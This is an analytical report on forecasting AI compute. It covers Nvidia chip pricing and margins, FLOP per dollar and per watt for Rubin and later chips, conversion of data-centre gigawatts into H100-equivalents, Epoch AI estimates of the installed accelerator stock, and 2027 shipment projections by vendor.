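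If Nvidia's average price rises 15% while its margin falls from 75% to 72.5%, its cost per unit must have risen by more than a quarter. A 15% price rise cuts the FLOP per dollar of an unchanged product by 13%, which cancels about four months of progress at the trend rate. Epoch AI's series won't reflect this drop unless Epoch changes its method, which holds most chips at one price for as long as they are on sale. The price rise will also account for part of the 75% revenue growth that Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028, so the number of chips sold will grow by less than 75%.

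### Estimating a price for Rubin Ultra or Feynman

For a product without a price, a forecaster can start by holding the seller's margin constant and scaling the costs:

**New price = old price × (silicon share × silicon ratio + memory share × memory ratio)**

The shares are fractions of the old product's cost, and the ratios compare the new product with the old. At the $53 per gigabyte that Bernstein expects for HBM4 in 2027, Rubin's 288 GB would cost about $15,300. If the GPU without its memory sells for $55,000 at a 72.5% margin, it would cost about $15,100 to make. An even split of cost between silicon and memory is therefore a reasonable starting point for Rubin. The table applies those shares to three possible versions of Rubin Ultra, assuming the same cost per die and per gigabyte as Rubin. All values are relative to Rubin.

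| Rubin Ultra version | Compute | Memory | Price | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dies, 1 TB | 2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Two dies, 512 GB | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Two dies, 341 GB | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Every version offers less peak compute per dollar than Rubin because memory increases more than compute does. Customers running large models may still find the extra memory worth paying for. The lower compute per dollar may explain why Nvidia has been testing versions with less memory.

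The one published price estimate, in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million*, is more favourable, but only for the original design. At that price, a rack with the 5 exaflops of FP8 that Nvidia announced in 2025 would offer 1.7 times as much compute per dollar as a $9.1 million Rubin rack. With half the compute, it would offer 0.9 times as much. The estimate includes about $1.5 million for HBM, which also looks too low for the original design. At $53 per gigabyte, that buys 28 TB, while 144 packages with 1 TB each would need about five times as much memory. Until Nvidia confirms the design, assuming no improvement in FLOP per dollar from Rubin to Rubin Ultra is safer.

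Competition sets the low end of the price range. Google's TPU v6e, on sale to cloud customers since 2024, provides 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar in Epoch AI's data, against about 2.5 × 10^12 for a $55,000 Rubin. Nvidia would have to cut Rubin's price by 29%, to $39,000, to match it. If Rubin's production cost stayed the same, a 72.5% margin would fall to 61%. The comparison favors Google, because Epoch AI bases the TPU's price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while an outside customer would also pay Google's margin. Nvidia is also unlikely to cut prices while it can sell everything it makes, and it expects supply to limit its sales at least through fiscal 2028. The low-price case therefore makes more sense for Feynman than for Rubin Ultra.

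Feynman has no published specifications, so this estimate assumes that its compute per dollar will rise with throughput as it did from the H100 to Rubin. Between those two chips, throughput rose 8.8-fold and throughput per dollar of chip price rose 4.2-fold, which is 8.8 raised to the power of about two-thirds. By the same relationship, Feynman would provide 1.6 times as much compute per dollar as Rubin if it had twice the throughput, and 2.5 times as much if it had four times the throughput. Over the two years between the products, these gains equal 26% and 57% a year, one below and one above Epoch AI's 49%. If competition also forced a 29% price cut, the two-year gains would rise to 2.2-fold and 3.5-fold.

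## Projecting FLOP per watt

Forecasters who all count peak FP8 could still estimate a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs at anywhere from 1.8 million to 3.5 million H100e, depending on how much power they allot to each GPU.

### From the chip to the site

Power figures come at four levels. A chip's thermal design power covers only the package. Server or rack power adds CPUs, switches and power supplies, and IT power adds the network between racks. Facility power also includes cooling and conversion losses. Epoch AI estimates the steps for Nvidia's GB200 racks:

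**Facility power = chip power × 1.53 (server) × 1.14 (other IT) × 1.4 (site)**

The factors multiply to 2.44, so the GPUs take about 40% of a site's power. The last factor is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power. Operators usually quote PUE as an annual average, but Epoch AI uses the ratio at peak load, which determines how many chips fit within a grid connection.

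The table applies the same site and network factors to the server figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Watts per GPU | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 700 | 1,200 |
| Server or rack | 1,275 | 1,830 |
| All IT equipment | 1,450 | 2,090 |
| Facility | 2,030 | 2,930 |

Based on facility power per GPU, a 100-megawatt site can power about 49,000 H100s. Dividing the site's power by the H100's 700 watts instead gives 143,000, which overstates compute by a factor of 2.9.

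These overheads are uncertain. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites 50–60% as the GPUs' share of energy in very large data centres, which would put an H100 at only 1.2–1.4 kilowatts. At a site cost of 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference between 1.4 and 2.03 kilowatts costs about 18 cents an hour.

### Nvidia's 100-megawatt site

The facility figure of 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin comes from Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt "AI factory" with 40,000 GPUs, which provide 700 exaflops of FP8 and 160 exaflops of BF16. That is 0.28 kilowatts per H100e in FP8 and 0.62 in BF16. An H100 site needs 2.03 kilowatts per H100e, so Rubin looks 7.2 times as efficient in FP8 and 3.3 times as efficient in BF16.

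But a rack alone can draw more than 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting, called MaxP, which is 3.15 kilowatts per GPU. The racks for 40,000 GPUs therefore have a combined rating of 126 megawatts, before any cooling. A 100-megawatt site can't run them all at full power, so it couldn't reach the 700 exaflops calculated by adding up the GPUs' specifications.

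The 40,000 figure depends on a power-management scheme called MaxLPS. Operators normally reserve enough power for each rack's maximum draw, although most racks use less most of the time. MaxLPS software reads the power use of GPUs and racks every few seconds, finds the unused allowance and adjusts each GPU's limit to keep the total within budget. Operators can then install more racks than the site could run at maximum draw. Hardware handles spikes that are too fast for the software. For example, Nvidia built 65 joules of energy storage per GPU into its GB300 racks, enough to power a GPU for about a thirtieth of a second.

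Nvidia's MaxLPS overview gives the same density, 400 GPUs per megawatt, but describes it as an illustrative inference scenario with a PUE of 1.1 and testing still in progress. At that PUE, a 100-megawatt facility has 90.9 megawatts for IT equipment, enough for 400 racks at 227 kilowatts each, or 28,800 GPUs. Nvidia says MaxLPS allows up to 40% more, which brings the total to about 40,000. The density on the specification page is therefore a best case, because it assumes the full 40% gain.

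The best case may be realistic for inference. Nvidia reports that in a test with DeepSeek-R1, MaxLPS cut the power set aside for each Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without reducing throughput, and both figures are far below 227 kilowatts. Training draws more power, and Nvidia advises sites that start with mostly training to install fewer racks at first. Reaching the PUE of 1.1 also requires a building designed for cooling water at 45°C, and is harder in a hot climate. An Arizona site may need extra cooling for much of the year, while one in Ireland may need it only in the hottest weeks.

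Nvidia's breakdown of a typical 100-megawatt site is less favourable than its Rubin example. Facility overhead takes 20 megawatts, rack losses take 10, and failures, restarts and checkpointing (saving progress) waste another 10, leaving 60 for AI work. If a forecast's utilisation figure already covers interruptions, subtracting the last 10 megawatts would count them twice.

For a training site, 28,800 GPUs is a better starting point, but it leaves no power for the network between racks. Including Epoch AI's 14% allowance for other IT equipment reduces the number to about 25,000, or 4 kilowatts per GPU. Also applying a PUE of 1.4 reduces it to 20,000.

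The world's existing chips are much less efficient than any of these cases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100e drawing over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts per H100e, for the chips alone. With the 2.5-fold overhead that Epoch AI uses for the whole fleet, the average is about 1.7 kilowatts, which is about 2.7 times Rubin's 0.62 in BF16 and six times Nvidia's FP8 figure for Rubin.

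### How much of the gain is hardware

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the leading chips double their FLOP/s per watt every two years. Data on the largest sites imply a similar rate. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at one site doubles every seven months, while its *AI energy use* finds that the record for IT power doubles every ten months. Compute therefore grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which means efficiency grows 1.43-fold a year.

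FLOP per watt rises with newer manufacturing processes, lower voltages, shorter number formats and closer packaging. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly its capacitance times the square of its voltage. A newer process makes smaller transistors with less capacitance, so each operation uses less energy. Lowering the voltage saves more, but the chip then has to run more slowly. If speed falls in step with voltage, a 10% cut in both reduces power by 27%, which is a 23% gain in work per watt. Designers can use this by building more arithmetic units and running them at lower voltage and speed. Shorter number formats save energy because their multipliers need fewer transistors and the chip moves fewer bits. Moving data also takes energy, so packaging dies and memory side by side helps by shortening the distance data travels.

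Comparing FLOP per watt at rated server or rack power removes differences in site overhead and power management, which helps show how much of Rubin's FLOP per watt comes from its number formats.

| Rated watts | A100 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per GPU | 810 | 1,275 | 1,830 | 1,940 | 3,150 |
| Per H100e, 8-bit | 2,580 | 1,275 | 720 | 770 | 360 |
| Per H100e, BF16 | 2,580 | 1,275 | 720 | 770 | 780 |

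On this basis, Rubin is 3.6 times as efficient as the H100 in FP8, but only 1.6 times as efficient in BF16. The 7.2-fold gain over an H100 site is therefore the product of three factors, which are 1.6 from better hardware at a fixed format, 2.2 from Rubin's extra FP8 throughput, and 2.0 from different assumptions about the site. Some of the last factor reflects real improvements in cooling and power management, but Blackwell sites can use many of these improvements too. In Nvidia's tests, MaxLPS made room for 39% more GB200 racks.

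Rubin has 1.6 times the BF16 throughput of GB300, a Blackwell system, and 1.6 times its rated power, so it is no more efficient in BF16 at rated power. Rubin can also run at a lower-power setting, MaxQ, which draws 187 kilowatts per rack according to the technical blogger manishklach. Even if the chips lost no speed at that setting, Rubin would be only 1.2 times as efficient as GB300 in BF16. In MLPerf training tests, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as GB300, so if both systems drew their rated power, its work per watt was between 14% lower and 17% higher.

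Over the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin, efficiency grew 37% a year in FP8 and 13% a year in BF16. The FP8 rate is close to Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year. But the chips Epoch AI cites for that trend are rated at 16 bits, and Rubin's 16-bit efficiency is far below the trend.

Feynman has no published power figure, so its projected efficiency depends on the assumed growth rate. At 40% a year, it would be twice as efficient as Rubin after two years, and at 13% it would be 1.3 times as efficient. The lower rate should be taken seriously, because to repeat Rubin's jump Nvidia would have to find another format to favour or shift still more silicon to FP8.

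The 2025 plan for Rubin Ultra listed 5 exaflops of FP8 and about 600 kilowatts per rack, which implied 1.5 times Rubin's rated efficiency. If Nvidia has halved the number of dies in each package, both figures are out of date, and until Nvidia publishes new ones it is safer to assume that Rubin Ultra will match Rubin's efficiency.

### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

AI companies often announce data centres in gigawatts without saying how many chips will go in them. Forecasters then run the calculation in reverse:

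**H100e = facility megawatts × chips per megawatt × H100e per chip**

The table does this for one gigawatt of facility power.

| Chips installed | Kilowatts per GPU | GPUs | H100e, FP8 | H100e, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.03 | 491,000 | 0.49 million | 0.49 million |
| GB200 | 2.93 | 342,000 | 0.86 million | 0.86 million |
| Rubin, rated power, PUE 1.4 | 5.03 | 199,000 | 1.8 million | 0.8 million |
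| Rubin, rated power, PUE 1.1 | 3.95 | 253,000 | 2.2 million | 1.0 million |
| Rubin, Nvidia's MaxLPS case | 2.50 | 400,000 | 3.5 million | 1.6 million |

A reasonable central value for Rubin sites used mainly for training is 2.2 million H100e per gigawatt. New sites built for inference could come much closer to 3.5 million.

Epoch AI applied this calculation to OpenAI, which disclosed 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that each year's new capacity held the mix of chips Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. It weighted the mix by power rather than by number of chips because a GB200 uses more power than an H100. It estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

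The estimate depends on whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they refer to IT power. If they referred to facility power, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e. An independent estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending came to 1.64 million, which supports the IT reading. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gave 506,000 H100e and the power method gave 384,000.

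Estimates for companies that use other chips need different conversion factors. Epoch AI uses 754 H100e per megawatt of IT power for Amazon's Trainium2 and about 1,009 for Google's TPUs. By comparison, Nvidia's H100 provides about 690 and its GB200 about 1,210. Anthropic uses chips from all three companies, and Epoch AI converted its reported 1.4 gigawatts into 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of that power from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%.

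The same method can produce a far too precise estimate from a distant announcement. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts was operating at the time. If the 9 gigawatts is facility power, it could run 4.4 million H100s, or enough Rubins to provide about 20 million H100e. Some of the later buildings will probably hold Feynmans. It is better to convert each year's new capacity using the chips likely to ship that year, and to count only capacity with a credible completion date.

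### Why scarce power favours new chips

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a Rubin drawing 2.5 kilowatts uses 20 cents of electricity an hour, about 5% of what it costs to own and run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) argues that operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. If operators could always get more power, efficiency would hardly affect which chips they bought.

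When a company's grid connection is fixed, however, every old chip takes up power that a new one could use. With the same overheads, one Rubin needs as much power as 2.5 H100s. It does the training work of 4.4 H100s if it runs at 10% of its peak and the H100s run at 20%, so replacing 2.5 H100s with one Rubin gains the work of 1.9 H100s. At $108,000 per GPU, spread over five years at 10% interest, the Rubin costs about $3.25 an hour to buy. The swap therefore pays once an hour of H100 time is worth more than about $1.70.

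H100s rented for about $1.30 an hour in August 2025, according to SemiAnalysis survey data cited by Epoch AI. At that price, the owner should have kept them rather than replaced them. But some customers have since renewed Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price, and at $2.60 an hour replacement is clearly worthwhile.

A company with spare power and little money would make the opposite choice at $2.60. Its H100s are paid for and cost about 57 cents an hour to run, so it should keep them and spend its budget on whichever new chip offers the most compute per dollar, which may not be the newest. Nvidia's higher prices for new chips offset much of their gain in compute per dollar, but they don't affect the gain per watt. In inference tests, Rubin delivered two to four times as much output per megawatt as GB300, whereas in training the two chips cost about the same per FLOP delivered.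 Nvidia accordingly markets its chips on efficiency. Its *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* argues that output within a fixed power budget determines a data centre's revenue, which is true only where power is the limit.

If power stays scarce, a forecast should give new chips a larger share of each year's capacity and retire old ones sooner. It should also allow for compute gained by upgrading existing sites, which would not appear in announcements of new power capacity. Refilling an H100 site with Rubins would raise its peak FP8 compute 3.6-fold within the same power limit.

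## Estimating how much compute is already installed

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI accelerators equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which roughly 15 million were running. The total sold will probably reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. If a forecaster extrapolates one of these figures at a constant growth rate, any error in it causes the same percentage error in the 2030 forecast. A forecast that adds expected sales of future products to today's stock is less sensitive to such errors, because today's stock will be only a small part of the 2030 total.

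These figures come mostly from Epoch AI's chip-sales database, which uses different evidence for each vendor.

### Nvidia's revenue divided by price

Epoch AI infers Nvidia's chip counts from the data-centre compute revenue that the company reports every quarter. For the H100 and the similar H200, from February 2024 to January 2025, the calculation goes roughly like this:

- Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion.
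- Software and cloud services account for a few percent, which leaves about $99 billion for hardware.
- Nvidia's comments to investors suggest that $11 billion came from the first Blackwells and about 13% from the H20, a weakened chip for China. That leaves about $75 billion for the H100 and H200.
- At an average price of $28,200, this comes to 2.7 million chips.

The database's median for calendar 2024 is also 2.7 million.

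The price is the weakest input. Press reports put the H100 at $20,000–25,000 by late 2024, but Nvidia also sells some complete servers, and the same total includes part of the revenue from their other components. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $25,000–32,000 per chip for that year. At $25,000, the same revenue would correspond to 3 million chips.

Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, while the model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's numbers would add about 0.9 million H100e, or 8% of Nvidia's total. But this comparison isn't a fully independent check on the model. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a bug that had made the model's prices too high. Fixing it raised the model's Hopper estimate above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total barely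 changed.

### Evidence for the other vendors

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, so the estimate starts from Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was about $20 billion in 2025. Custom accelerators brought in about 65% of this, and Google probably paid about 90% of the custom accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's margin to its estimate of what the chip costs to make, including silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. A TPU v7 costs roughly $5,000 to make and sells to Google for about $12,000.

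Estimates of installed compute depend more on the mix of chip models than on the number of chips. A billion dollars buys about 226,000 H100e if spent on TPU v6e, but only about 74,000 H100e if spent on the older v5e. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions, mainly by assuming that Google switched between TPU generations faster. The revision raised Google's estimated compute by 36% but its estimated number of chips by only 5%.

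The best evidence for Amazon is the company's statement in its February 2026 results that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI had previously estimated 2.5 million, based on satellite images of Amazon's largest sites and guesses about those sites' share of all Trainium2 chips. In late January, Epoch AI was still "relatively confident" that the number exceeded 2 million.

AMD reports revenue from AI GPUs and server CPUs together, but it disclosed that the GPUs earned over $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI infers the GPUs' share of revenue in later quarters, then divides by price to estimate the number of chips. It has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on other analysts' chip counts. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, which may include only chips made entirely in China. Epoch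 AI uses 800,000, or 0.53 million H100e. Using the lowest figure instead would reduce the world total by only about 2%. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, adds about 0.03 million H100e for the year.

### How Epoch AI makes its intervals

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the intervals for Nvidia, Google and AMD. A program draws a value for each uncertain input, such as the price or product mix, from a range that Epoch AI considers plausible, then calculates the number of chips. It repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the estimate is 541,000 chips, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000.

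The intervals depend on ranges chosen by judgement. Epoch AI calls its intervals for Huawei's unit counts "relatively unprincipled", and it gave none for Trainium in January. Forecasters also can't assume that errors average out across quarters, because a wrong H100 price shifts every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

Past revisions show how wrong the totals can be. The TPU revision added about 0.8 million H100e and the Trainium revision removed about 0.7 million, each around 4% of the world total. The two nearly cancelled out by chance. A margin of 15–20% either way, or about 17 to 24 million H100e at the end of 2025, seems reasonable, though this range is a judgement, not a calculated interval.

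### The stock by vendor and chip

Epoch AI's total of more than 15 million H100e dates from January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The later figure of about 20 million includes the rest of 2025's sales and the revisions. The table, in millions of H100e, adds fourth-quarter sales from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* to Epoch AI's January data and uses the lower Trainium2 count.

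| Vendor | Sold through 2025 | Share | Sold in last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 67% | 2.96 |
| Google | 3.8 | 19% | 0.98 |
| AMD | 1.2 | 6% | 0.23 |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 5% | 0.22 |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 3% | 0.13 |
| Total | 20.4 | 100% | 4.5 |

The mix of chips in recent sales is very different from that in the stock. The B300 made up 58% of the compute that Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025, and the H100 and H200 only 5%. But of the 11.4 million H100e that Nvidia had sold since 2022, the H100 and H200 still accounted for 4.3 million, the B200 for 4.0 million and the B300 for 2.4 million.

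Epoch AI estimated its growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by fitting an exponential curve to the compute sold each quarter. The 90% interval is 2.7 to 4.1, which compounds to between 53-fold and 283-fold over four years. Even that range assumes the trend has stayed the same, but it has apparently changed. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since then.

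The stock of compute can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge like the one in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, although the compute added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. The two growth rates converge if sales growth stays steady, so sales growth is the better guide to future growth.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute grew 2.6-fold over the latest year, a rate that would raise the total from 20 million H100e to 52 million by the end of 2026. Alternatively, if quarterly sales grew from 4.5 million H100e at 2.5-fold a year, vendors would sell about 33 million during 2026, bringing the total to 53 million. Google seems to be growing faster than this, as Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

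### From chips sold to chips running

Vendors book a sale when they deliver the chips, sometimes to a server manufacturer rather than to the company that will run them. Someone still has to build the servers, take them to a data centre and connect them. CoreWeave once said installation alone took about three months, but by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI assumes a total lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter.

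If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and every chip starts running *L* years after its sale, then

**Running share = g^(−L)**

Suppose the stock of chips sold triples each year and chips start running six months after they are sold. The chips running today are then those sold by six months ago, when the stock was 3^(−0.5), or 58%, of its present size. Of 20 million H100e sold, 11.5 million would be running and the other 8.5 million (42%) would be in transit, in storage or partly installed. If the lag were one quarter, about 15 million would be running and only 24% would not.

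When a company's stock of chips grows faster, the same lag before new chips start running leaves a larger share of the stock unused. Epoch AI estimates that 74% of Meta's chips were running at the end of 2025, compared with 69% of Google's, whose chip stock had grown 3.7-fold that year.

A constant lag lowers the amount of running compute but not its growth rate. If the lag lengthened from one quarter to two over a year, running compute would grow only 2.3-fold while the stock of chips sold tripled. The lag may have lengthened in a similar way in early 2025, when overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months after delivery.

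A shortage of power would have the same effect. Epoch AI argues that buyers won't keep ordering chips they can't power, so strong sales are evidence that there was no severe bottleneck shortly before. This argument is persuasive over a year or more, but weak for the latest few quarters, because a customer may accept chips without having power for them in order to secure future supply.

Applying one lag to every chip can also overstate how much of the stock is not yet running. Suppose the stock triples each year, two-thirds of chips wait a year, and the rest start at once. Then 56% of the stock is running, but a forecaster who applied the median lag of one year to every chip would estimate 33%. The chips that start immediately come disproportionately from the newest and largest batches.

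### Retirement and failure

Epoch AI's sales database does not subtract retired chips, but its separate, older series on Nvidia chips shows the compute from old generations shrinking. By late 2023, the compute from Volta, Nvidia's 2017 generation, had fallen by about a quarter from its peak. That loss was equal to less than 1% of the total compute from Nvidia chips in late 2024.

Permanent failures matter more than retirement because they also affect new chips. If a fraction *f* of chips fails each year and the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year, the share of the stock lost is *f* ÷ (*f* + ln *g*). When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, this share is close to *f*, so a 5% annual failure rate removes about 5% of the stock. The interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training would imply an annual failure rate of 17% if each had destroyed a GPU, but many had other causes, such as software and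 network faults. Subtracting 5% is a reasonable allowance until operators publish better data. With that allowance and a one-quarter lag between sale and operation, 50 million H100e sold by the end of 2026 would mean about 37 million running.

### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI thinks chips from the designers it doesn't track probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, or at most about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The known cases suggest the missing amount is smaller. Intel hoped to sell up to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each rated at about one H100, and probably fell short. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's throughput. Microsoft's Maia chips and those of startups such as Cerebras are harder to estimate. Epoch's count also excludes gaming GPUs, and it omitted Amazon's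 Trainium3, which had only just launched.

The database also omits chips sold before its coverage starts, which is 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for most of the others. Epoch AI's older series estimates Nvidia's stock at the end of 2021 at 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If that figure counts dense 16-bit operations, it equals about 0.3 million H100e, less than 2% of the stock at the end of 2025.

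The pre-2022 chips still affect growth rates measured from an early date. In the sales database, Nvidia's cumulative total grew 3.7-fold a year from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, because it started close to zero. Adding those chips lowers the rate to 2.8-fold. The 3.3-fold estimate avoids this problem because it uses quarterly sales.

### Why other estimates differ

Counts of known machines give much lower totals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that its dataset contained only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity, so the world total would be five to ten times the dataset's sum. Companies don't have to announce their clusters, and chips spread across many small sites are hard to find. Coverage has improved, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. But that percentage relies on an estimate of the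 world total, so it can't confirm the total.

Totals by owner should match totals by vendor, but Epoch AI's didn't for a time. In April 2026 it found that its chip-ownership data had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Figures copied from that data before the correction are too high.

An earlier outside estimate, *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, put 2023 production at around 1 million H100e, close to the 1.3 million in Epoch AI's sales database, of which 1.1 million are Nvidia's. Both rely on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so they could share the same error. Stronger confirmation would require evidence that doesn't depend on revenue, such as Amazon's count of its own chips, which cut Epoch AI's Trainium2 estimate by 44%.

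## Projecting shipments from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and others

Vendors could sell AI chips equivalent to between 58 and 84 million H100s in 2027 if their products arrive on time, compared with about 33 million in 2026. A forecaster has to estimate each company's volume separately, then check that the combined total fits within the output of the few factories they share.

### Nvidia's revenue divided by price

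Nvidia is the easiest vendor to project because it forecasts its own revenue. After sales of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, it expects $130 billion in the next one, plus or minus 3%. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028, from 70% to 75%. Converting that forecast to chips takes five steps:

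- Fiscal 2027 revenue comes to about $420 billion, counting the first quarter at the $78 billion Nvidia had forecast. Growth of 75% gives $735 billion in fiscal 2028.
- Data centres bring in 93% of revenue, or $684 billion.
- Networking takes about a fifth of that, leaving $547 billion for compute.
- Removing another 10% for separately sold CPUs, inference chips, software and cloud services leaves $492 billion for GPUs.
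- If buyers spend a fifth of this on Blackwells at $50,000 each, they get 2.0 million. The other four-fifths buys 4.3 million Rubins at $92,000 each, or 6.2 million at $63,000.

The result is 60 million H100e at the lower Rubin price and 43 million at the higher one. The lower price is Morgan Stanley's $55,000 per GPU plus the reported 15% increase for 2027. This price is appropriate if server makers supply most of the rest of the rack. The higher price is based on Nvidia's figure of $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt, or $100,000 per GPU, with a fifth subtracted for networking and the same 15% then added.

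Shipment estimates for Rubin's first quarter depend heavily on the assumed price per GPU. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price. The platform's $20 billion in revenue could therefore represent 200,000 GPUs at $100,000 each or 364,000 at $55,000.

The 10% deduction is a guess, larger than the few percent removed for 2024 because Nvidia now sells more standalone CPUs. According to 东方财富网, Nvidia expects total CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. The networking share is also uncertain. It was 15–20% in recent years, but the links inside large racks have been pushing it up.

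The quarter for which Nvidia forecast $130 billion has 14 weeks instead of 13, so quarterly revenue would grow by 12% but weekly revenue by only 4%. To reach $735 billion from there, its revenue would have to grow about 17% a quarter throughout fiscal 2028, and nearly a third of the year's revenue would arrive in the last quarter. Fiscal 2028 ends a month after calendar 2027, so at that growth rate, treating them as the same year overstates 2027 revenue by about 5%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about price.

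### Checking the forecast against commitments

Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers had reached $390 billion by October 2026. These are costs, so they can't be compared directly with revenue. At a gross margin of 72.5%, $735 billion of sales in fiscal 2028 would cost Nvidia about $202 billion to produce, so the commitments cover almost two years of production at that rate.

That makes the revenue forecast credible, but it doesn't establish how much will arrive in 2027, since some of the supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Shilov also gives a larger total of $540 billion, which includes commitments to customers. Promising to support a customer's data centre doesn't secure any memory or wafers, so $390 billion is the right figure for this check.

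In March 2026, Huang expected orders for Blackwell and Rubin to reach $1 trillion through 2027, twice Nvidia's earlier estimate, according to Invezz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang sees $1T AI chip demand by 2027*. That figure is now too low to be useful, because Nvidia's latest forecasts imply more than $1 trillion of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2027 and 2028 alone.

Nvidia assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China in its guidance for the quarter ending in January 2027, so a change in export rules could raise sales above the forecast if Nvidia had chips to spare.

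### What the other vendors have announced

The table shows recent and planned chips from other vendors, as announced by spring 2026. Throughput is in dense FP8, or the closest available equivalent.

| Chip | Vendor's date | PFLOP/s | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 288 GB |
| AMD MI455X | Second half of 2026 | 20 | 10.1 | 432 GB |
| AMD MI500 series | 2027 | Not published | – | Not published |
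| Google TPU v7 | November 2025 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 192 GB |
| Google TPU 8t | Late 2026 | about 6.3 | 3.2 | 216 GB |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 144 GB |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Not stated | about 7.6 | 3.8 | Not published |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 128–144 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 2 | 1.0 | 288 GB |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | January 2026 | 5 | 2.5 | 216 GB |

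Two of these throughputs are inferred. The TPU 8t figure is half the FP4 speed Google gave, and the Trainium4 figure is three times Trainium3's FP8 throughput, which is the increase Amazon promised.

**AMD** publishes detailed specifications but not its AI GPU revenue, which Epoch AI estimates at about $7.2 billion in 2025, a fifth of the company's total revenue. AMD says it expects "tens of billions" from data-centre AI in 2027. If that means $20–40 billion, and each MI455X sells for $60,000 including its share of the rack, AMD would ship 330,000 to 670,000 GPUs, or 3.4 to 6.7 million H100e.

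AMD's customer contracts support the middle of that range. OpenAI and Meta each agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years. Each company's first gigawatt is due to start in the second half of 2026. If an MI455X needs 4 kilowatts of facility power, like a Rubin at its rated power, one gigawatt can power 250,000 of them, or 2.5 million H100e. Completing both companies' first gigawatts in 2027 would take about 5 million H100e. AMD's recent sales are a reason for caution, though. Its AI revenue fell between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and its inventory of finished products, which includes other chips, doubled during 2025.

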